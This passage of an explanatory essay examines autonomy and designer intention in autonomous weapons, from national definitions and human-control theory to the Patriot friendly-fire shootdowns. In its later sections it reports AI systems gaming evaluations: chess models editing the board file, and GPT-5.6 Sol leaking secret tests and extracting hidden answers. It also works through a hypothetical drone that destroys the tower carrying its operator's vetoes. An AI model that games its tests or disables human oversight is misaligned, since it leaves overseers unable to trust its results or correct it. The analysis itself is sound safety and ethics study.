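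Britain has withdrawn the document that contained the definition. British military terms now appear in the Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023), which adds to NATO's terms. According to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, the Lords committee recommended in December 2023 that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly later reported that the government was reluctant to do so.

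France and China defined autonomous weapons as independent of both operator and programmer. A French paper of 2016 described a weapon with no link to the chain of command. Because programmers could not foresee every situation, the weapon would most likely have to teach itself. It could then select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set. France concluded that such a weapon would be unpredictable and that none existed. The Dutch definition of 2017 is nearly the opposite on independence from the programmer, since it covers weapons that attack targets matching "predefined criteria".

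China's 2018 paper listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons: lethality, no human intervention during the whole task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution", by which the weapon learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. A landmine arguably has the first four, but it falls outside the Chinese category because it doesn't learn. The Zaporizhzhia drone would fall outside it too unless it kept learning in flight, and there is no sign that it did. The drone doesn't fit the French description either, because its code specified what kind of object to attack.

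The French and Chinese texts are position papers for United Nations talks and, unlike a military directive, were never in force. A later draft from the talks, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, provisionally describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is again independence from the operator. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128 and reported that the text was not yet public, so the final description may differ from the draft. The parties to the treaty under which the group works will meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review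 Conference*.

### Autonomous power

A landmine and a robot that patrols a border are both independent of their operators, but they differ in what Hellström calls "autonomous power". It has three parts: actions, the ways the agent can affect the world; interactions, its awareness of events and adaptation to them; and decisions, the algorithm that turns what it senses into what it does. A landmine can only explode, senses only whether its trigger is active, and explodes if and only if the trigger is active.

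Hellström plots weapons and robots on a chart of autonomous power against lethality. By lethality he means a weapon's physical ability to kill when used as intended, which could be thought of as the expected number of casualties. Knives and guns are at the low end of autonomous power. A crossbow has slightly more than none, because it carries the arrow to the target by itself. The Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, navigates on its own but carries no weapons. Tomahawk cruise missiles are highly lethal and fairly high in autonomous power, since they find their way by comparing the ground below with stored maps and images. The Phalanx and the SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun that can fire by itself in automatic mode, have more autonomous power than the Tomahawk. A humanoid like the Terminator would come close to a human in autonomous power, but Hellström rates it less lethal than a Phalanx.

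A dotted line on Hellström's chart marks off machines that can kill as a result of complex internal decisions. He cares about this boundary because he expects people to blame machines more readily as their autonomous power grows. The chart is only illustrative, since he placed the weapons by intuition and says the axes may not be linear.

Autonomous power also doesn't show how independent a weapon is from its programmers. Hellström counts both the ability to learn and the complexity of the algorithm towards autonomous power, but programmers can write a complex algorithm by hand. A weapon could therefore gain a lot of autonomous power because its programmers wrote more code, without becoming any more independent from them.

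### Agent type and learning

Designers can write the content of an agent by hand or produce it through training, whether the agent is reflex (like a landmine), goal-based, or utility-based (able to weigh outcomes). An agent's type therefore doesn't show how independent it is from its programmer. The munitions in this table are invented.

| Agent type | Fixed: designers wrote the content | Learned: training supplied the content |
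|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Dives when a signal matches a stored signature | Dives when a neural network trained on images reacts to what the camera sees |
| Goal-based | Plans towards a written goal, using a hand-built model of the radar's power supply | Plans towards the same goal, using a model learned from records of power cuts |
| Utility-based | Uses scores of +10 and −100 that designers entered, and a written formula for the probability of a military target | Uses scores learned from commanders' past decisions, and a probability learned from recorded signals |

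One way to test for independence from the programmer is to keep the code and change the training data. The fixed munitions have no training data, so they would behave as before. The learned reflex munition, if retrained on pictures of buses, would dive on buses.

By this test, a more elaborate kind of agent is not necessarily more independent of its programmers. A utility-based munition with fixed content is less independent of them than a simpler reflex munition with a trained network. The utility-based munition's designers can calculate its firing threshold from the scores they chose, and if it holds fire, they can repeat the calculation to find out why. The network's designers can't write down what it reacts to.

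A planning agent can do things its designers never thought of, but this alone does not make it independent of them. The designers who gave the goal-based munition the goal "the radar is silent" did not choose the power station as a target. The program's search did, and a munition with one written rule could not have found that plan, so this ability does depend on the type of agent. The plan still follows from a goal and a model that the designers wrote, and with enough time they could have worked it out themselves. If surprising the programmers were enough to make a weapon independent of them, a script of a million hand-written rules would also be independent once it had grown too long for anyone to follow.

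Training does not remove the designers' influence either. CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, observed that AI developers had become closer to "data collectors" and "trainers" than to traditional programmers. Whoever chose the training pictures for the Zaporizhzhia drone strongly influenced what it would attack, without writing a rule for recognising targets. Designers' influence weakens if the weapon keeps learning in use, because its behaviour then depends partly on events that neither developers nor users control, as Hellström points out. Taddeo and Blanchard cite a United Nations research report's warning that a system that keeps learning is no longer the one officials checked before deployment.

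Real weapons may combine the two columns, as the Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have done. A munition with hand-set scores might get its probabilities from a network. The scores would then reflect its designers' values but not their beliefs about the world. It therefore makes more sense to ask where each part of a weapon's behaviour came from than to give the whole weapon one grade.

### Autonomy as setting one's own ends

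Philosophers usually mean something stronger by autonomy. An autonomous person can consider what is worth pursuing and adopt or reject an aim for their own reasons. Müller says this stronger notion is the basis for responsibility and personhood, while technical autonomy is a matter of degree and relative to human control. In his view, responsibility implies autonomy but not the reverse, so a machine can have considerable technical autonomy without being responsible for anything.

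The different senses of autonomy are easy to confuse, even for specialists. More than a hundred researchers from many fields discussed the word's meaning at a 2011 meeting in Groningen. Hellström reports that they reached no definition, and that recurring terms included independence, self-ruling, internal goal and intention. A landmine is independent of its operator, and a planning munition has an internal goal in the sense that its program represents one, but neither is self-ruling in the way a person is.

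A munition that learned its scores from commanders' decisions would be fairly independent of what its programmers wrote, but it would still reproduce the commanders' priorities. A soldier ordered to destroy a radar can question whether the war is just, and refuse. The munition can hold fire because the expected score is too low, but it can't judge whether disabling radars is worth doing.

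## What it means for a weapon to carry out its designer's intention

A munition that can't judge whether disabling radars is worth doing has to get its purpose from people. It carries out their intention faithfully if it does what they intended because they intended it, not by luck. This is fairly easy to check for a rifle, since the person firing it usually has a particular target in mind. It is harder to check for an autonomous weapon, because its designers may finish their work years before anyone knows what it will strike.

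### Intending a kind of target

For centuries, soldiers aimed at something before firing. *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) describes how this changes with autonomous weapons. People specify the target abstractly in advance, and the weapon's target is whatever fits that predefined rule. A soldier who points a gun may be wrong about what the object is but knows which object they mean to hit, whereas a designer who writes a rule knows only what kind of object they mean, not which objects will fit.

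People often have general intentions like this. Someone who sets a mousetrap intends to catch a mouse, though no mouse in particular, and if the trap catches one, we say they meant to catch that mouse. Similarly, the designers of the radar-hunting munition can intend it to destroy a radar that the enemy has not yet built.

A designer's intention usually includes more than the rule the weapon follows. Ganascia and colleagues noted in 2018 that signature-matching software cannot assess the situation around an object, such as whether civilians are nearby. This is still true of any weapon that only matches signatures, however well it matches them. If the designers meant "an enemy radar with no homes next to it", they have built only the "enemy radar" part into the weapon.

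Sometimes designers can't turn their intention into a rule. They may intend a weapon to attack only fighters, for example, but have no way to specify what a fighter looks like. Ganascia and colleagues argue that if people can't tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, it is an illusion to expect a machine to learn the difference from the same photographs. This argument doesn't cover machines with better information than the photographs contain, though it is hard to think of a sensor that could tell whether children are playing.

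### Letter, purpose and reasons

A weapon's behavior can match the letter of its specification, the purpose behind it, or the designers' reasons for pursuing that purpose. For the reflex version of the munition, the letter is to dive on the source of any matching signal in the marked area. The purpose is to stop enemy missiles from hitting friendly aircraft. The reasons might include saving the crews' lives and winning the war without needless harm to civilians. These reasons limit how far the designers would go to achieve the purpose.

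A weapon's software can run exactly as written and still produce a result its designers did not want. A munition that dives on a captured radar now in friendly hands follows its instructions but defeats their purpose. The goal-based munition that attacks the power station achieves its written goal and protects the aircraft, but designers who wanted to spare civilians would never have accepted the blackout it causes at the hospital.

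Armies have the same problem with people, so orders often include a statement of the commander's intent, a short account of what the operation is for. Subordinates can then change the plan when circumstances change. A lieutenant ordered to silence a radar so that aircraft can pass will call off the attack after learning that friendly troops now hold the radar. Elkus, in War on the Rocks, compares software agents to such subordinates, who can react to a sudden emergency without losing sight of their overall orders.

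The comparison is limited because the lieutenant knows things that the order leaves out. The lieutenant knows without being told that blacking out a hospital is unacceptable, and can radio back when unsure. Designers could put the commander's intent into a munition as a goal or a set of scores, but the program would follow these literally, and they would leave things out too.

### Whose intention counts

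The designers, the commander and the operator usually have different but compatible intentions. The designers intend to make a munition that destroys certain types of radar wherever people send it. The commander intends to destroy the radars in one valley tonight, and the operator intends to launch the munition as ordered. A strike on one of those radars carries out all of these intentions.

The designers' intention can conflict with the commander's. Suppose a commander wants to close a civilian airport and has staff load the signature of its weather radar into a munition designed to attack military radars. The strike then carries out the commander's intention but goes against the designers'. We need the designers' intention to judge whether the munition worked as it should, and the commander's to judge whether this was the attack the commander wanted. The operator's intention matters more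 when the operator still has a choice, such as whether to call off the strike.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should follow. The reasons must be human, but they may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. People have to make the moral decision about which reasons are relevant. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would give society's traffic rules priority over one driver's peculiar reading of them.

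The reasons can also be bad, so a weapon can carry out an intention faithfully and do something terrible. In another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count the weapon as under human control and the commander as culpable.

### The right result by the wrong route

Suppose a software fault makes the munition dive at midnight, regardless of what its seeker has detected. It happens to be above its intended target, an enemy radar, and destroys the radar. The designers, the commander and the operator all get the result they wanted. But the munition does not carry out their intention, because it would have dived even if it had been above a school.

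Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which an intention helps to cause the intended result, but in the wrong way. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss a well-known example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's plan caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The designers' intention likewise helped to cause the midnight strike, because the munition would not have existed without it. Faithful execution also requires the intention to guide what the weapon does.

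A weapon can get the right result for the wrong reason even if its software has no faults. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled new pictures correctly, but it relied only on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone trained on pictures of tanks in mud might hit every tank on a muddy test range and later attack a tractor in a ploughed field. Correct hits are therefore weak evidence that a weapon is carrying out its designer's intention, unless the testers also try tanks on grass and tractors in mud.

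Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build this idea into the first of their two conditions for meaningful human control, a disputed standard of human influence that many people want applied to the use of force. They adapt both conditions from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own.

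The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It would register children at the target if they were present, and only then. If the people's reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. The system doesn't have to be perfect, but people have to decide how reliable it must be. The midnight munition fails this condition because its dive depends on a clock and not on the radar.

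The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

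Tracking is close to fidelity to reasons, and people can improve it without changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. By the same logic, a mine behind a guarded fence tracks its users' reasons better than an identical mine in an open field. But the condition depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that two people who disagree about which moral reasons matter in an attack may also disagree about whether the weapon was under control.

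### Behaviour that no designer had in mind

In her 2006 paper *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that machines never really act apart from the people who make and use them. She holds that artefacts have "intentionality", the philosophical term for being directed at something. A computer system has no mental states and never forms an intention to act, but its designers built it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and its users put that design to use. Whatever it does therefore involves the intentionality of its designers, its users and the system itself.

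Johnson applies this to a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, so she thinks it is a mistake to treat the explosion like a natural event.

One objection is that some machines, like the munition that attacks the power station, do things no designer had in mind. Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns better ways to break in. Neither its designer nor its user may end up knowing exactly how it works. She replies that it still learns as its designer programmed it to. In her view, the designer and the user are taking a risk by releasing something whose consequences they cannot foresee.

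This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning disconnects a machine's actions from the people behind it, but it doesn't show that the machine did what those people intended. Human intentions explain the landmine's explosion, although nobody intended the child's death. Likewise, the designers' goal explains the attack on the power station, but they did not intend that attack.

### A test for intention

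Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention precise enough to calculate with. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

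The utility-based munition assigns a score of +10 to a military hit and −100 to a civilian one. If the probability that the emitter is military is 0.95, the expected score for firing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Holding fire scores 0, so the munition fires.

If a military emitter would be destroyed whether or not the munition fired, holding fire would score 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, more than the 4.5 for firing. The munition would not fire, so by this definition it intends the military hit. If instead a civilian emitter would be destroyed whether or not the munition fired, holding fire would score 0.05 × (−100) = −5. The munition would still fire, so the civilian hit is a side effect.

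Under the definition, necessary steps towards a goal are also intended. The goal-based munition would therefore intend to destroy the power station, since it wouldn't need to attack if the station were going to fail anyway, but it would not intend to black out the hospital. The designers intended neither, but this mismatch alone doesn't make the munition unfaithful. They might have welcomed an attack on the radar's own generator even if they had never thought of it. The power station is different because attacking it conflicts with something else they cared about.

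Ward and colleagues refine the definition to handle agents with several reasons for acting and outcomes that happen by chance. In one example, a spy sends signals to submarines to lead them into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine wanders into the minefield by chance, the spy has not intentionally caused this.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a similar, earlier definition in which, roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues object that the formal version lets an agent intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence.

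We can use the calculation to find out which outcomes a program's choices depend on without deciding whether the program has a mind. Some people would not describe any of this as intention when the agent is a machine. Ganascia and colleagues, for example, think that at the present stage of the science it makes no sense to say that a weapon intends to kill.

### When designers know the error rate

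Swiatek argues that autonomous weapons that identify people biometrically, for instance by their faces, would require the deliberate targeting of non-combatants. Their software estimates how well a person matches a stored record, and some matches will be false. Because these errors are a statistically necessary part of how the weapon works, Swiatek counts the resulting deaths as deliberate. Even if these deaths were fewer than the accidental deaths other weapons would cause, the weapon might still violate the requirement of right intention, a condition on the just use of force that Swiatek traces to Augustine.

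Suppose 10,000 people pass a drone's camera, and the drone's database contains records of only the fighters among them. The drone attacks everyone its software matches to a record.

| Fighters among the 10,000 | Share of fighters recognised | Share of other people falsely matched | Fighters attacked, on average | Other people attacked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 9.9 |
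| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 1.0 |

With 100 fighters present, about one in eleven of the people attacked is not a fighter. With only ten, the same drone attacks slightly more non-combatants than fighters. These figures support Wood's criticism, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, of arguments based only on the system's reliability, because the result also depends on where the commander sends the drone. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly treats the conditions under which commanders must take greater care as more important than the technology. In the last row, the designers have required a closer match, so the drone misses more fighters but attacks far fewer other people.

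By the usual test, the designers foresee the deaths caused by false matches but don't intend them, because the plan would work at least as well if no false matches occurred. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same answer. The designers would intend the deaths if the plan needed them, as in a version of the trolley problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss. In that case, diverting a runaway trolley onto a loop of track saves five people only because it hits a man whose body stops it, whereas the deaths of the people the drone misidentifies contribute nothing to its mission.

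A defender of Swiatek could answer that non-combatants killed by mistake differ from windows broken by a distant blast, because the drone selects and attacks each of them as a target. A soldier who mistakes a stranger for an enemy also intends to shoot that person, but may honestly believe the person is a fighter. The designers know in advance that some of the drone's matches will be wrong, which makes it hard to call the deaths mere accidents. Still, although the designers foresee such deaths, they are not aiming to kill non-combatants.

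Swiatek's conclusion is more plausible under a broader notion of intention. Ward and colleagues contrast their definition with the legal notion of indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. In the first row of the table, the drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking any one passer-by for a fighter. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 9,900 people is more than 99.99 per cent. So the people who design and field the drone on this scale indirectly intend some non-combatant deaths.

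### Can a refusal be faithful?

Designers can also build a machine to disobey its user. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo tested this in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) with simulated rescue vehicles, not weapons. Each vehicle moved around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, which the rules barred it from entering. A user assigned it one victim to rescue, and it could carry two at a time. It had to reach a victim within 45 units of time to save them.

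The researchers ran five designs through the same 1,000 random scenarios. In one condition, hazard zones also slowed the vehicle down. These are the results from the other condition, in which they did not:

| Design | Behaviour | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Pursues the assigned victim and ignores the rule | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Turns aside for other victims when a scoring formula favours it | 63.3% |
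| Deontic | Pursues the assigned victim but avoids hazard zones | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Turns aside for others and avoids hazard zones | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The dutiful vehicle rescued an average of 1.54 victims per run, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic vehicle, and neither entered a hazard zone. When hazard zones caused delays, the amoral vehicle's success rate with the assigned victim fell to 72.6 per cent, while the deontic vehicle's was 81.3 per cent. Avoiding hazards therefore carried out the user's order better than simply heading for the victim, but only because of the delays.

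When these vehicles rebel against their users, they still carry out their designers' intentions. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote every rule that tells a vehicle when to depart from its task, so a utilitarian vehicle that leaves its assigned victim behind is doing what they built it to do. The dutiful vehicle behaves a little like a subordinate who understands the commander's intent, though it has no information about why the user chose a particular victim.

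A munition could have a similar rule, such as holding fire on a matching radar if its camera detects people nearby. Holding fire because of that rule would carry out its designers' intention. If it held fire only because ice had jammed its controls, the civilians would be just as safe, but by luck. A munition that learned from commanders' past decisions might also hold fire in a situation nobody had foreseen. To find out whether it did so as its designers intended, testers would have to check whether it would still hold fire if the civilians were gone.

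Commanders would need to know about any such rule before launch. If they send in aircraft assuming the munition will have destroyed the radar, but the rule has prevented it from attacking, the crews could be killed.

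## How weapons come to depart from what was intended

Weapons sometimes depart from people's intentions because a part breaks, but they can also do so when the software does what someone specified or trained it to do, in a situation where nobody wants that. For example, a munition that holds fire without its commander's knowledge may be working exactly as its designers built it. How the software does this depends on whether the weapon follows rules, plans towards a goal, weighs scores or has learned from data.

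### A case the rules did not cover

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot combines a radar, computers and missile launchers to defend an area against missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies the objects on its radar by fixed criteria, much as a reflex agent does. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

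The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and their failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Tornado's answering device had a fault that its crew didn't know about. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and their query got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

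The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the criteria were too broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than only the known threat from Iraq. The board also found other contributing factors. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded a second, simpler set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

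The American investigation put more weight on the faulty device. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and nobody was disciplined.

On either account, the computer applied its criteria correctly and the crew obeyed their rules, but the result defeated the purpose of both. Broad criteria make sense for designers who don't know where a weapon will be used and who fear missing a real missile more than raising a false alarm. But the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects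 at 4,000 to 1. If the answering device had failed on only one flight in 1,000, there would still have been 41 flights by silent friendly aircraft, more than four for every missile, so silence alone was weak evidence of an enemy.

People had foreseen the problem, although the rules didn't allow for it. The board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Its designers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are more numerous and harder to tell apart. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

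The Army at first told units not to use the Patriot's automatic mode, but they used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots began reacting to false targets on 18 January 1991, two days before the first real missile attack in that theatre. Units later switched to a manual mode so that operators could decide when to fire. According to Hawley, however, the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode too much. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

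### Reaching the goal by unwanted means

The goal-based munition that attacks a power station is hypothetical, but AI systems have done similar things in tests. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a much stronger program, but did not tell them to win only by playing the game. Some of the models edited the file that stored the position of the pieces.

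In such tests, language models receive a goal and work out the steps themselves, so they can produce unwanted plans, as goal-based agents can. They are not goal-based agents in the textbook sense, because nobody wrote a search procedure into them.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found the problem on a larger scale when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The evaluation estimated the model's "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task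 disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
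| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although they all come from the same runs. An evaluator who checked only whether the model met each task's literal requirements would have greatly overestimated how well it did what the task's designers wanted.

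METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In 2026, AI agents also acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, and METR says the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts to get around restrictions.

### Scores with something missing

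In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator for forbidding some attacks, because this kept it from earning points. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had been describing a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

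News outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The story illustrates how a missing term in a utility function can matter, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

Suppose the drone scores 10 points for each site it destroys and 0 for everything else, always hits what it attacks, and has a 30% chance of being forbidden to attack any given site. If it obeys, its expected score is 7 per site. If it destroys the tower first, no veto can reach it, and it scores 10 per site. No points are deducted for destroying the tower.

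The designers might respond by scoring the loss of the tower at −5. With one site to attack, destroying the tower now yields 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than the 7 for obeying, so the drone obeys. With two sites, obeying yields 14 and destroying the tower yields 20 − 5 = 15, so the drone attacks the tower again. If the designers had tested the drone only against single sites, they would have concluded that the penalty worked.

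This result assumes that the drone is allowed to attack whenever it receives no veto. If it needed an explicit "yes" before each attack, destroying the tower would not help it. The result also assumes that the drone's model of the world includes the operator and the tower, and that the drone can choose to attack them.

Designers who set these rewards and penalties have to consider more than how bad each outcome is. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes how programs were trained to fight simulated air battles. The reward for each kill depends on the angle to the opponent's tail and how much ammunition remains. The designers set an especially high penalty for leaving the permitted area. They wanted an aircraft that shot down two opponents and then crossed the boundary to end with a negative total, so the penalty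 had to be worth more than two kills. If it were worth two and a half, an aircraft in a larger battle could shoot down three opponents, leave the area and still have a positive total.

The designers said they also set the penalty high because aircraft might cross the boundary only rarely, so a small penalty would have had little influence on what the program learned. A number in a training reward can therefore reflect how often something happens as well as how much the designers mind it. A lawyer could read the hand-written scores of the utility-based munition as moral judgements, but might misunderstand a training reward by reading it the same way.

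### Training that teaches the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The designers have to reward something they can measure, as a proxy for what they want. If the proxy differs from what they want, the program learns to increase the proxy.

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 are an early example from air combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited teams to submit programs for simulated one-on-one dogfights. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the teams, the entries ranged from hand-written rules to fully learned systems, and there were eight finalists. This team's program switched between several learned policies, each specialised in one aspect of the fight. The team also used reward shaping,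 which gives a program points for steps towards a win, because early in training it wins too rarely to learn from wins alone.

In the final event, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It often flew straight at its opponent and fired its gun at close range. Air Force training rules restrict such head-on attacks because the aircraft could collide, but a simulated collision endangers nobody. Whether the program departed from what its designers intended depends on the use they had in mind. A commander might accept the risk for an uncrewed aircraft in a real battle, but pilots who had to train alongside it probably would not.

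Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a character crosses obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded it for getting the coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often went past it to the end. It still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

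A weapon with this fault could be more dangerous than one that stops working in new surroundings. If a munition's training scenarios always placed enemy radars on airfields, it might learn to attack airfields instead of radars, and then fly competently to a civilian airport and attack it.

A third problem arises when the training data differ from the battlefield. The winning AlphaDogfight program received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors don't provide. DARPA and the Air Force later moved from simulation to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. In April 2024 they announced that AI programs had flown it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could take over but did not have to during the dogfights. The developers had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

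These flights showed that engineers can transfer air combat software trained in a simulator to a real aircraft, but that doing so takes a lot of correction. They are weaker evidence of who would win a battle because the Air Force did not publish the score, the aircraft fired no weapons, and the pilots followed safety rules that an enemy would not.

### Several systems together

Patriot's second shootdown in 2003 shows how failures can arise between systems. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Hawley says they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

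On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker. There was no missile to find, so it homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

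With the launchers on standby as a safeguard and the batteries in automatic mode, the ordinary order to "get ready" had become the command to fire. Nobody had designed this combination. Hawley calls such events "normal accidents," a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that unexpected interactions in some complex systems will inevitably cause failures, even if no one can predict which ones.

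The official summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre had ordered two missiles launched. It did not explain how a plane could look like a faster missile. Hawley's account offers an explanation, but it is one specialist's recollection from 14 years later. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true, since commanders can reject a board's recommendation. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

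According to Central Command, the crews became more confident as their reports agreed. That would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. If two radars each show a false missile once in 100 cases, for unrelated reasons, both will show one only once in 10,000. But if the same aircraft or interference causes both errors, the second report adds almost no evidence. Connecting more sensors to a weapon therefore makes it safer only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

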